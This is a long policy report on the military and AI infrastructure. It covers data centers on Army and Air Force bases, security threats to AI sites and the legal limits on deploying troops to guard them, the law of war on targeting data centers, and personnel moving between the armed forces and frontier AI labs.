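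The Army would receive rent for 50 years and some of the computing capacity. Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, while the military would have access to a more secure part of the complex. Bisnow reported that the Army would be entitled to a percentage of the capacity but gave no figure. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands the base, said that such a facility could securely hold records like every soldier's pay and entitlements. Army officials also mentioned drone warfare and targeting.

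El Paso's benefits are less certain. State and local governments can't tax federal land, but section 2667 allows them to tax a tenant's interest in it. The city and county might collect property tax on the buildings, depending on whether Carlyle or the Army ends up owning them. Officials said the project wouldn't affect residents' water or electricity bills, but Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, complained in a May letter to Driscoll that the public had seen no detailed projections or enforceable commitments (Escobar, 2026).

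Escobar also objected to the schedule. The Army planned to start the environmental review almost as soon as it signed a term sheet with Carlyle, and finish it before the end of 2026. She pointed out that reviewers can't properly assess a project whose power and water supplies are undecided. This is her strongest objection, because those supplies account for most of the harm that residents fear. She also asked why the data center had to be at the edge of the base, next to homes, when Fort Bliss is larger than Rhode Island. Army representatives had said that sites farther inside would interfere with training and testing.

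### The security argument away from bases

Politicians also cite national security in arguing for data centers on private land. In April 2026 Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, argued that every state had an obligation to allow them, because refusing would let China win the technology race.

The Justice Department made a similar argument in the Mississippi pollution lawsuit involving xAI, the developer of Grok. The plaintiffs, led by the civil rights organization NAACP, object to a power plant that supplies xAI's data centers around Southaven, Mississippi, and Memphis, Tennessee. In June the department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

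Terrill reports that Stanley disclosed US forces had used Grok to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days of the war with Iran. Stanley did not explain what Grok did in those strikes. He added that Grok runs inside Maven, a military system for targeting and intelligence, whose users process almost two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on the top-secret network. He equated that to up to six million pages of text.

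These figures are good evidence that the military uses AI heavily, but they don't show that it needs this power plant. Stanley argued that without the plant, xAI would lose the capacity to train future versions of Grok, which would impair the Pentagon's ability to keep up with adversaries. Both steps are open to challenge, because xAI might buy electricity elsewhere or reduce the plant's pollution, and the Pentagon also buys models from OpenAI and Google. Stanley's concern was also about future versions, so a shutdown wouldn't necessarily remove the Grok model the military already has.

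The argument also has no obvious limit, because almost every large AI company now sells to the Pentagon and could claim that enforcing pollution law at its sites would weaken national defense. If military need does justify an exemption, Congress could write one. Unlike a general appeal to security in a private lawsuit, a statute could name the facility, set a time limit and require the operator to reduce the harm.

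### Is a base a good place for a data center?

Developers are building on military bases partly because the Army has thousands of acres to offer, while few private owners have a thousand empty acres to lease. Building on a base may also be faster, because a developer deals with one landlord and the president has ordered agencies to speed up permits. When the Army announced the projects, Waldemar Szlezak of KKR, an investment firm that part-owns Dugway's developer, CyrusOne, said the AI race would go largely to whoever built infrastructure fastest. The speed advantage remains unproven, since the Army doesn't expect Dugway to start operating until fiscal year 2029.

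The military's need for computing is the better argument. In a Washington Post essay summarized by Fortune (2026), retired general David Deptula argued that nearly every military function depends on moving and processing data quickly, which makes data "a strategic asset". A secure data center on a base would help meet that need, but one full of commercial customers would help only if the military could take over some of its capacity in an emergency. The terms of the lease therefore matter more than the data center's location.

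Physical security is a weaker reason than it seems. Taylor argued that the military has to protect its servers and that bases are useful for this, and troops do have more legal freedom to guard a base than a private site. But the Air Force intends, where feasible, to "move the fence" so that data center workers can come and go without passing through base security, which would leave the building on military land but outside the base's perimeter. Escobar worried that the Fort Bliss site, at the edge of the base, would be a soft target, and the Army had not finished its anti-terrorism assessment when she wrote. A base may also make a commercial building more attractive to an enemy, as Iran's attack on the Amazon site in Bahrain suggests.

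Opponents complain that residents have less say over a base than over other land. The Army decides which land to offer and which developer to select, and the public often can't enter a base to see what is happening. Ralph Carrasco, who lives near the Fort Bliss site, told In These Times that his community was getting most of the damage "with no compensation for it". The Army held a public listening session, but it had already chosen the site and developer by then. Its January terms do require companies to obey applicable state and local laws.

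The magazine also calls the companies "war profiteers" for gaining from federally controlled land. The companies must pay fair market rent, which partly answers this charge. An appraisal of empty desert may still undervalue the lease, because the developer also gets quick federal approval and a place to build its own power plant. The public could judge whether the price was fair if the Army published the appraisal and the value of any services it accepted instead of cash.

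Some of the opposition comes from veterans. Veterans for Public Lands, a nonpartisan group founded by former service members to protect federal land such as national parks, called for a pause on data centers on public land shortly before the Army's November invitation became public. Kime (2026) covered the campaign in the Military Times article *Veterans call for protecting public lands amid data center push*.

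Polls show that most Americans don't want a data center nearby. Gallup found in March 2026 that seven in ten opposed building AI data centers in their area. In August, a University of Pennsylvania survey put opposition to new local data centers at about three in five, up sharply from roughly four months earlier. The two polls may differ because of their wording, so the lower figure in August doesn't mean that opposition fell over the summer. Cook notes that people under 30 were the most opposed, although younger people usually take to new technology more readily. Neither question was about military bases, where some people might accept a project they would reject elsewhere.

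In November, voters in ten states approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers. The House of Representatives voted almost unanimously to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to curb the energy costs of data centers, Executive Gov reported. Such a law could help El Paso's residents if the Fort Bliss complex connects to the local grid, but it would do little about pollution or the aquifer. Local restrictions may not cover the bases. The Army tells its tenants to follow "applicable" local law, and the federal government could argue in court that a local ban on data centers does not apply to its land.

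## Who guards AI sites, and may soldiers do it?

Private companies guard nearly all AI sites in the United States and call the local police when something happens. A governor can add soldiers fairly easily by sending the state's National Guard. A president would need a legal basis to post federal troops at a private lab, and the usual threats to labs don't provide one.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

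US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Amazon said that on March 1 drones "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one landed near a third in Bahrain, damaging all three. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted the power supply.

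Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that one fire or power cut shouldn't disable two zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the drones took two of the UAE's three zones offline, so a customer who followed the usual advice and kept copies of their systems in two zones could have lost both. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers. Services in the region were still disrupted on March 11, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

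Iran gave US military work at the Bahrain site as its reason for the strikes, but that doesn't explain the two sites that drones struck directly. Iran also threatened other data centers in the region, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Ukraine has attacked similar targets. Its drones have struck the Russian online retailer Wildberries and disrupted internet services, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

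### Threats to sites and staff in the United States

The known physical attacks in the United States were allegedly carried out by individuals, not armies. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he had written about AI's danger to humanity. They charged him with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard. Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that gunfire hit the same house days later.

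Attackers have also gone after people and equipment outside the AI companies. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data center. In Mesa, Arizona, a grand jury indicted a man over an explosion and fire in June at an electrical substation (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). The substation supplies a nearby data center (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*), but that alone doesn't show that the data center was the target.

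Soldiers at a data center would not have prevented any of these incidents, which happened at homes, an office and a utility's property. A fence doesn't stop insiders either. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named people, inside or outside the organization, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure. Hackers can also attack a building's cooling systems or door controls without touching the AI models.

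### RAND's five security levels

Preventing theft of model weights requires yet another kind of protection. In a 2024 RAND study, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop, and roughly estimated the size of each attacker's operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
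| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The top two levels differ in how badly a state wants the weights. An intelligence agency that spends $10 million on a lab as one of many targets may give up when it meets good defenses. One that has made the lab a national priority can, in a single operation, recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

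RAND expected labs to need government help to reach the fifth level. However much it spends, a lab has no way of knowing which methods a rival state keeps in reserve, and government hackers could test its defenses with techniques that no private security firm has. This work calls for intelligence officers and engineers rather than soldiers.

### Who guards the sites now

Data center owners mostly decide their own security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Some employ guards, and others hire contractors such as Salute, which provides services to 80 percent of data center operators worldwide and supplies guards and technology from the start of construction. A few owners have bought robot dogs or built their own substations. When several companies share a building, they also share responsibility for protecting it,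 which makes it harder to tell which company was responsible for a particular failure.

Public agencies have a smaller part. The FBI has increased its contact with data center operators, and local police respond to emergencies. Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs want a role in planning, along with money or other support from the industry. CISA, the cyber defense agency, had begun to study how a data center failure might spread to hospitals and other services, but that work stopped during the partial government shutdown in early 2026. At a House hearing that April, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, made six recommendations for improving CISA's work with owners. None of the proposals Bloomberg Government reported from the hearing involved troops.

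No American troops are publicly known to have guarded a privately owned AI site. A small or classified detachment could escape notice, but a visible National Guard deployment probably would not. Soldiers guarded Los Alamos during the Second World War, but the government owned that laboratory.

### If a governor sends the National Guard

The easiest lawful way to put soldiers at a private data center is for the state's governor to send them. A governor can call up the state's National Guard under state law and pay for it from the state budget, or the federal government can pay under Title 32 of the US Code while the governor stays in command. The Nevada National Guard worked this way in 2020, when up to 1,400 of its members helped health departments with Covid testing and vaccination.

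The Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law, doesn't cover National Guard members under a governor's command, so they can stop an intruder or make an arrest if state law allows it. Some are already trained for this. Alaska's Guard has a reaction force whose duties may include site security and protecting critical infrastructure, according to KTOO's *Gov. Dunleavy approves deployment of Alaska National Guard to Washington D.C* (2025).

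A governor still has to follow the Constitution and the state's rules about when soldiers may act. In November 2025 a Tennessee judge ruled that the governor had probably exceeded his authority under state law by sending the National Guard to fight crime in Memphis, and the state appealed. An AI company would normally have to agree before soldiers were stationed on its land, although the governor could put them on the public roads outside.

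### If the president sends federal troops

Under Title 10, the president commands both the regular armed forces and any Guard members called into federal service. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use these troops to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Courts mostly ask whether soldiers take a direct part in policing, for example by searching or arresting people. The Pentagon can lend equipment to police and share information with them, which might include help with detecting drones. But soldiers who may not detain trespassers would be of limited use as guards. The lab couldn't remove this restriction by inviting the troops in, because a company can't waive a criminal law.

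The Act would not stop the Army from placing air defenses near a data center in wartime, because shooting down an Iranian missile is defense against a foreign attack, not law enforcement.

For anything closer to policing, the president would probably turn to the Insurrection Act, the main exception Congress has written. It lets the president send troops into a state at the state's request, as George H. W. Bush did during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. The president can also send them without a request if unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence deprives people of their rights and the state fails to protect them. A violent crowd that occupied a data center and overwhelmed the police might meet one of these conditions, but a spy copying model weights would not. The wording is loose, though, and courts have traditionally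 largely deferred to presidents on whether an emergency exists.

Presidents also claim a power, found in no statute, to use troops to protect federal property, staff and functions. Trump relied on it in a June 2025 memorandum that let the Guard and regular forces protect immigration officers and other federal officials at work. States United's *Sharing the Facts About Domestic Military Deployment and State Authority* reports that the administration sent 700 Marines to Los Angeles days later. California sued, and in September a federal judge found that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. The government appealed the ruling.

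A private lab is neither federal property nor a federal office. An administration could argue that the lab performs a federal function when it runs models for the Pentagon, much as the Justice Department cited military need to defend xAI's power plant in Mississippi. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because if a supply contract were enough, the president could send troops to almost any large American company.

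The Supreme Court considered part of this dispute in *Trump v. Illinois*. Trump had called Guard members into federal service to protect immigration officers around Chicago, and a lower court had blocked the deployment. On December 23, 2025, the justices voted six to three to leave the block in place. Trump had relied on section 12406 of Title 10, which lets a president call up the Guard when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". The government took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers. The Court thought the phrase probably meant the regular military, so the section would apply only where the military could legally enforce the law.

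The government named no statute allowing the military to execute the laws in Illinois and relied instead on the protective power. But the executive branch has long maintained that protecting federal property and staff doesn't count as executing the laws, and so doesn't violate the Posse Comitatus Act. The Court pointed out that if this is correct, the same work could hardly count as executing the laws under section 12406.

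The order makes it harder for a president to take over a state's Guard and send it to a lab. But it was an interim order about one section of one statute. The justices did not decide how far the protective power goes, and they did not rule on the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that the Court's reading could lead presidents to use regular troops instead of the Guard.

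### If the data center stands on a base

A commander can use soldiers to protect a military base, and courts generally don't consider this a violation of the Posse Comitatus Act because it serves a military purpose. The commander can also bar people from the base, and anyone who returns after being barred commits a federal crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

Private data centers on leased land complicate this, particularly where the Air Force plans to move the fence so that the building lies outside it. *United States v. Apel* (2014) suggests that moving the fence does not by itself end the commander's authority to exclude people. The commander of Vandenberg Air Force Base had barred an antinuclear protester, who then returned to a designated protest area beside a public highway, on base land outside the closed section. The Supreme Court held that the trespass law covered the area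 because it remained under the commander's responsibility. The authority that a lease leaves to the commander therefore matters to developers and residents. If the lease makes the tenant responsible for security, private guards may patrol land from which a military officer can still exclude protesters.

### How nuclear plants divide the work

Some former officials and industry advisers told Bloomberg Government that security at data centers should be closer to that at nuclear plants. Private guards protect nuclear plants too, but under much stricter rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, defines the kind of attack that a plant's owner must be able to defeat. The owner pays for an armed force, and the commission tests it with mock assaults at least once every three years.

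The commission's rules do not require a plant's operator to defend it against an attack by an enemy of the United States. In 2007 the commission also declined to require operators to defend against attack from the air, leaving that to the government.

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, many governors sent National Guard members to nuclear plants. Soldiers stayed at some of them for years, including Indian Point, north of New York City. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to strengthen their own guard forces, and private guards remained the plants' permanent security.

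Data centers have no equivalent of the commission's rule. Nobody has told owners which attacks they must withstand at their own expense and which are the government's responsibility, so the two sides might not discover a gap until after an attack. A division like the nuclear one would be useful, though the requirements could be lighter because a damaged reactor can contaminate the surrounding area, while the worst effects of losing a data center usually fall on its users. The owner can reduce those effects by keeping spare capacity elsewhere, which is partly why American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends building more data centers.

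### Would military protection do more good than harm?

People who want military protection can argue that companies can do little against a state's weapons. Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves from "a bomb being dropped by an F-16". They can do little more against a swarm of military drones. Companies also have reason to spend too little on security, because much of the loss from an outage falls on others, such as the Gulf banks whose payments stopped. A government can decide that avoiding those losses is worth public money.

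This supports air defense, warnings and emergency reinforcements, but not permanent sentries at American sites, where the recorded threats are arson, gunfire and sabotage, all of which police already handle. Distance from Iran doesn't fully protect those sites, since attackers can launch small drones from inside the target country, as Ukraine did in Russia. Finding such a plot would still be mainly the FBI's job.

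Soldiers could also discourage lawful protest. Most Americans oppose a data center in their area, and opponents will often protest at the gate. A resident might reasonably stay home if armed troops were standing there, even with orders to leave protesters alone. The effect would be worse if people saw the soldiers as protecting a private project from its neighbors, as they might at a disputed site like Fort Bliss. A governor could reduce the problem by keeping troops inside the perimeter and leaving crowds to the police.

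Temporary deployments can also be hard to end. New York mobilized more than 8,000 Guard members to staff its prisons after guards went on strike in 2025. *New York Guardsmen worked almost a million hours as prison guards* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that nearly 2,600 were still there in August 2026. A prison can't operate without guards, so the state had little choice until it could replace the strikers. An AI company would have less excuse for a long deployment, but it would also have less reason to hire its own guards while the public was paying for soldiers. Setting an end date and requiring the company to repay the cost would address most of this problem.

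### When is a data center a lawful target?

Military use can make a civilian building a lawful target in war. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, sets two conditions. The building must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the treaty, but governments widely treat these conditions as binding on everyone.

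A data center that runs a targeting system during a war could easily meet the first condition. It may not meet the second if the military can move the job to another region within minutes, because an enemy would then gain little from destroying the building. The case for targeting a building that hosts only a few soldiers' office software would be much weaker. Iran's statement about US military work in Bahrain is relevant but falls far short of meeting this test, because it doesn't establish what the work was or what Iran would gain by stopping it.

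Even when a target is lawful, an attacker must call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of a payment system or a hospital's records, since the rule lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects but not lost services.

The United States has weakened its own position by interpreting military objectives broadly. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, they include some economic targets that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. An adversary could use the same reasoning against American data centers that earn money for defense suppliers or keep the wartime economy running.

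Whether an AI site is a lawful target depends more on what its computers are used for than on who guards it. Soldiers and air defense batteries are lawful targets in war, but a civilian building does not become one merely because troops protect it, though their presence could still draw fire toward it. Under the treaty, governments must also keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, which is a good reason to run military models in separate buildings. Separation would protect a bank's data better than sentries would, although it costs more than sharing a commercial cloud.

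### The dispute over critical infrastructure

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government recognizes 16 sectors, including energy and information technology. AI is not one of them, though data centers and labs may fall partly within existing sectors.

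Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) calls on the president to add AI as a sector. The proposal covers models and their weights, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to users. It applies CISA's four tests for a new sector, which ask:

- whether the parts serve a common function
- whether a disruption would be debilitating
- whether existing rules leave sector-wide risks unmanaged
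- whether formal coordination would help

The group's evidence is most persuasive on the second test. A few companies make the models that many other businesses build on, so one flaw could affect banks, utilities and government offices at once.

Designation would bring practical help, but it would not change the Posse Comitatus Act or give the president a new power to send troops. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that companies in a designated sector can get threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often for free. He expects agencies to fight over who leads. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA in charge, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in Trump's AI policy.

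CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, is not persuaded that AI belongs on the list of critical infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as something that critical infrastructure produces, and says the data centers and communications networks behind it are "probably critical". He wants the agency to focus on the particular assets whose loss would do the most damage rather than on entire industries. His approach makes more sense for physical protection, because a few giant sites matter far more than hundreds of small ones. It works less well for a flaw in a widely used model, because the flaw is not confined to one site.

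The two sides may not need to settle this. Under ANCHOR-CI, a program the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. A frontier lab could then receive most of the help without a new sector or a long dispute between departments.

Civil liberties concerns would remain. Boguslaw (2026) writes in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups want a designation partly so that AI companies and federal police can exchange more information about Americans. His sources expect this to increase surveillance of AI's critics. The attack on Altman's home shows why a lab and the FBI might need to share information about a specific threat, but a designation could also make it easier to pass on the names of people who only attended a protest. This worry has a precedent in state law. Since 2017, more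 than a dozen states have raised penalties for trespassing at pipelines and other sites that they define as critical infrastructure, largely after protests against oil pipelines. A federal designation of AI would not automatically extend those laws to data centers, but it would give state legislators an argument for extending them.

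## Who moves between the armed forces and the AI labs?

Few people are publicly known to have moved between the US military and the frontier labs, but some are very senior. Technology executives serve part-time as Army officers, and lab engineers with security clearances support models on classified networks. Some officers spend a year at companies, and former officials join labs after leaving government. These groups have different employers and report to different organizations.

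| Person | Employer | Who directs the work | What they may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment 201 officer | A company, plus the Army for a few weeks a year | Army superiors, while on duty | Military information needed for an assigned task |
| Cleared company engineer | The lab | Lab managers, within the contract and government security rules | Classified systems that the job requires |
| Officer on a company placement | The military | The company day to day, with the officer still under military command | Whatever the company chooses to share |
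| Former official | The lab | The lab | Company secrets, and government secrets only with a current clearance and a need to know |
| South Korean research conscript | The company | The company, under a state agency's supervision | The company's research |

### Detachment 201

On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Their unit is called Detachment 201, and the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes its members as part-time senior advisers.

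Officers usually reach the rank of lieutenant colonel in the second decade of a career. Doctors and lawyers also join the Army directly as officers, but most start lower, as captains or majors, according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. The rank carries less weight inside the Pentagon. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) describes it as often the minimum for getting into meetings.

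*Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (Task & Purpose, 2026) reports that members sign an eight-year contract and owe at least 112 hours of service a year. They can work remotely. The unit now has seven officers, so their combined minimum is 784 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. Part-time pay at this rank is roughly $10,000 a year. Sankar, who sold about $368 million of Palantir stock in 2024, promised to give his Army pay to charity.

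The first four skipped the usual six-week course for new officers and the Army's fitness test, and had up to two weeks of training instead. The Army was stricter with the three who joined in June 2026. They can do part of the course online, but must pass annual fitness tests and qualify with a weapon. The three are Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. The unit has weaker ties to the labs than its original membership suggested, because none of the three was working at a frontier lab when they joined, and by then the Army was listing Weil as a former OpenAI executive.

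At first, an Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the executives would advise on "broader conceptual things like talent management". Their work has since become more concrete. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits them with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and defense against drones. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told the news site DefenseScoop that they also helped place software developers in combat units and apply methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots.

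All of these accounts come from the Army, which hasn't said which officer did what or what changed as a result. The missing details matter because some of the work is close to what the members' companies do. Palantir sells software for managing supply chains, and Meta has a partnership with Anduril, which makes military drones.

### The conflict-of-interest rules

The Army's public position became much firmer within a year. In June 2025 a spokesman said the four officers would make no purchasing decisions. But Military.com reported that they would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon, and that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of potential conflicts of interest.

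A year later, another spokesman listed stricter rules in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, and the law bars them from selecting vendors. They also file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task. Miller said Sankar could not work on any AI program as a reservist. The Blaze, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said members also may not share information with their civilian employers.

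Some of these limits were already law. Section 208 of Title 18 makes it a crime for federal officials, including reservists on duty, to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances or their employer's. The term covers choosing between Palantir and a competitor, but generally not broad policy that affects many kinds of business, such as whether the Army should train more programmers.

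A strategy for autonomous systems could fall between the two, because it might enlarge a member's market without naming any product. Reviewing each task is a sensible way to handle such cases. But the disclosures are confidential and the Army doesn't publish its reviews, so outsiders can't check whether the reviews work.

Michael Obadal, formerly a senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army, its second-highest civilian post, in September 2025. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that he promised to give up any remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company. These terms are stricter than those for members of Detachment 201, who can keep their company jobs and shares, leaving recusal as the main protection. The stricter terms make sense because Obadal's post is full-time and carries real power over purchasing.

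In July 2025 the advocacy group Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. In its letter, which MeriTalk covered, the group warned of "a real risk" of self-dealing but did not allege that any had happened. OpenAI announced a defense contract worth up to $200 million within days of the ceremony. The timing is weak evidence of favoritism, because Anthropic, Google and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling a month later, and none of them had an executive in the unit.

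### Company engineers with security clearances

A lab's ordinary support staff can't log in to a classified network, so the company needs employees with security clearances, which the government grants after a background investigation. Even these employees may see only the secret files their jobs require.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promised that cleared engineers would help government users and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI didn't say how many staff it would provide or what the researchers could inspect or stop. It presented them as one check on misuse, together with classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited requests. OpenAI would run the classifiers itself, which it claimed would let it "independently verify" that the military respected its limits.

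Anthropic's experience suggests that clearances alone don't make such checks possible. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, told a court that cleared Anthropic staff had developed models for classified use. But according to AIChief's account of his declaration, the company could not see what government users typed or change a model without the Pentagon's approval. Anthropic had a legal interest in stressing how little control it had, because the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in how the military used its technology (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

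Cleared staff can therefore check how the military uses a model only if they can see records of that use. OpenAI's plan is better in this respect if its classifiers work on the classified network as the company describes, but outsiders cannot confirm that they do.

A researcher who found misuse would have few options. They could report it to a cleared manager or the Pentagon's inspector general, but secrecy law would prevent them from telling a journalist or an uncleared colleague. The company could object or end the contract, but it could not overrule a commander. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

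The case for using cleared engineers as technical help is stronger. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran, specialists worked directly with staff at Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies. Programmers who watch users struggle with a tool will usually fix it faster than those who receive a written request months later. But working so closely with users could also make a company engineer reluctant to report them.

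### Officers placed inside companies

The military has sent officers to work in companies for decades. Under the services' Training with Industry programs, an officer typically spends up to a year at a firm and then returns to a military job that uses what they learned. The Secretary of Defense Executive Fellows program, which dates from the mid-1990s, sends a small class of officers to large companies each year. Hosts have included Google. The officers stay on active duty with military pay. Because these programs cover many industries, their overall size does not show how many officers have worked at frontier labs.

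A separate law lets the Pentagon and companies lend each other civilian employees. A company can keep paying an employee it lends to the Pentagon. The law bars that person from seeing trade secrets or other nonpublic information of commercial value to their employer. This would be hard to enforce for an AI researcher, because their employer could learn something from almost any competitor's bid.

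Placements at AI labs could fix a weakness the Pentagon found in its own oversight of contractors. In 2022 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, reviewed how well contractors were following its guidelines for responsible AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, some contractors had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance. An officer who had spent a year watching a lab test its models would know what to ask for. But the officer might come back preferring that lab's products, so the military should keep them away from the company's contracts for a while.

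### Former officials at the labs

Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, led both the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024. That June, Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The appointment helped because labs need to defend themselves against state hackers, and few people know more about how those hackers work. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013, feared surveillance and called the appointment a betrayal of the public. There is no public evidence that Nakasone gave the NSA access to OpenAI's users. Nakasone no longer works for the NSA and, as a director, has a legal duty to OpenAI.

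As Army secretary, Dan Driscoll swore in the second group of Detachment 201 officers, and only months later he joined OpenAI. Anthropic has recruited former officials too. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary.

Federal law restricts what former officials can do for a new employer. They may never represent it before the government on a specific contract or case they personally worked on. Senior officials generally can't lobby their old department for at least a year, and the ban lasts two years for the highest-ranking generals. Former officials can still explain to a lab how the Pentagon makes decisions, which may be much of what the lab is paying for.

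Moves like these are routine in the defense industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 officials in 2019 who had recently left the Pentagon. Such moves have also led to corruption. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, negotiated a job with Boeing while handling its contracts, later admitted to favoring the company, and went to prison in 2005. Nothing comparable has come to light at a frontier lab, but the labs' large military contracts are only a few years old.

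### South Korea's research conscripts

South Korea requires most young men to serve in the military, usually for 18 months in the army. Some with advanced science or engineering degrees can instead spend three years as "technical research personnel" at approved universities, institutes and companies. Those at companies do a few weeks of basic training and then work as ordinary employees on company pay. The government's Military Manpower Administration approves the employers and checks that the conscripts are doing research. In 2019 the government announced that it would cut new places from 2,500 a year to 2,200.

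Unlike Detachment 201, which brings company expertise into the army, the South Korean program gives companies researchers who would otherwise be soldiers. The program does not put officers in a company's management or give the armed forces a say over its products. The main risk is to the conscripts, who have good reason to put up with a bad employer because they may have to finish their service in the ordinary way if they lose an approved post. The United States could not easily copy the program, because it has had no draft since 1973.

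### Does the military need these people?

The 2022 review backs supporters' claim that the armed forces lack expertise, but the claim that they cannot hire it is too strong, because the Pentagon is hiring technical people in several ways. It announced a "War Force" of young technologists who would serve for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). The Army also takes people with three to five years in technology jobs as lieutenants and captains, and has cut the time it takes to commission an officer directly from more than 18 months to about six. A similar Navy Reserve unit drew more than 200 applications within weeks (Breaking Defense, *Navy sees scores of applications for tech-focused Reserve unit, mirroring Army push*).

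The Pentagon can't easily hire someone who knows how a lab is training its newest model, because that person would have to leave the lab and their knowledge would soon be out of date. Slow security clearances are another obstacle. Vincent (2026) reports in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the Defense Innovation Unit is testing a type of contract meant to speed up clearances for startups.

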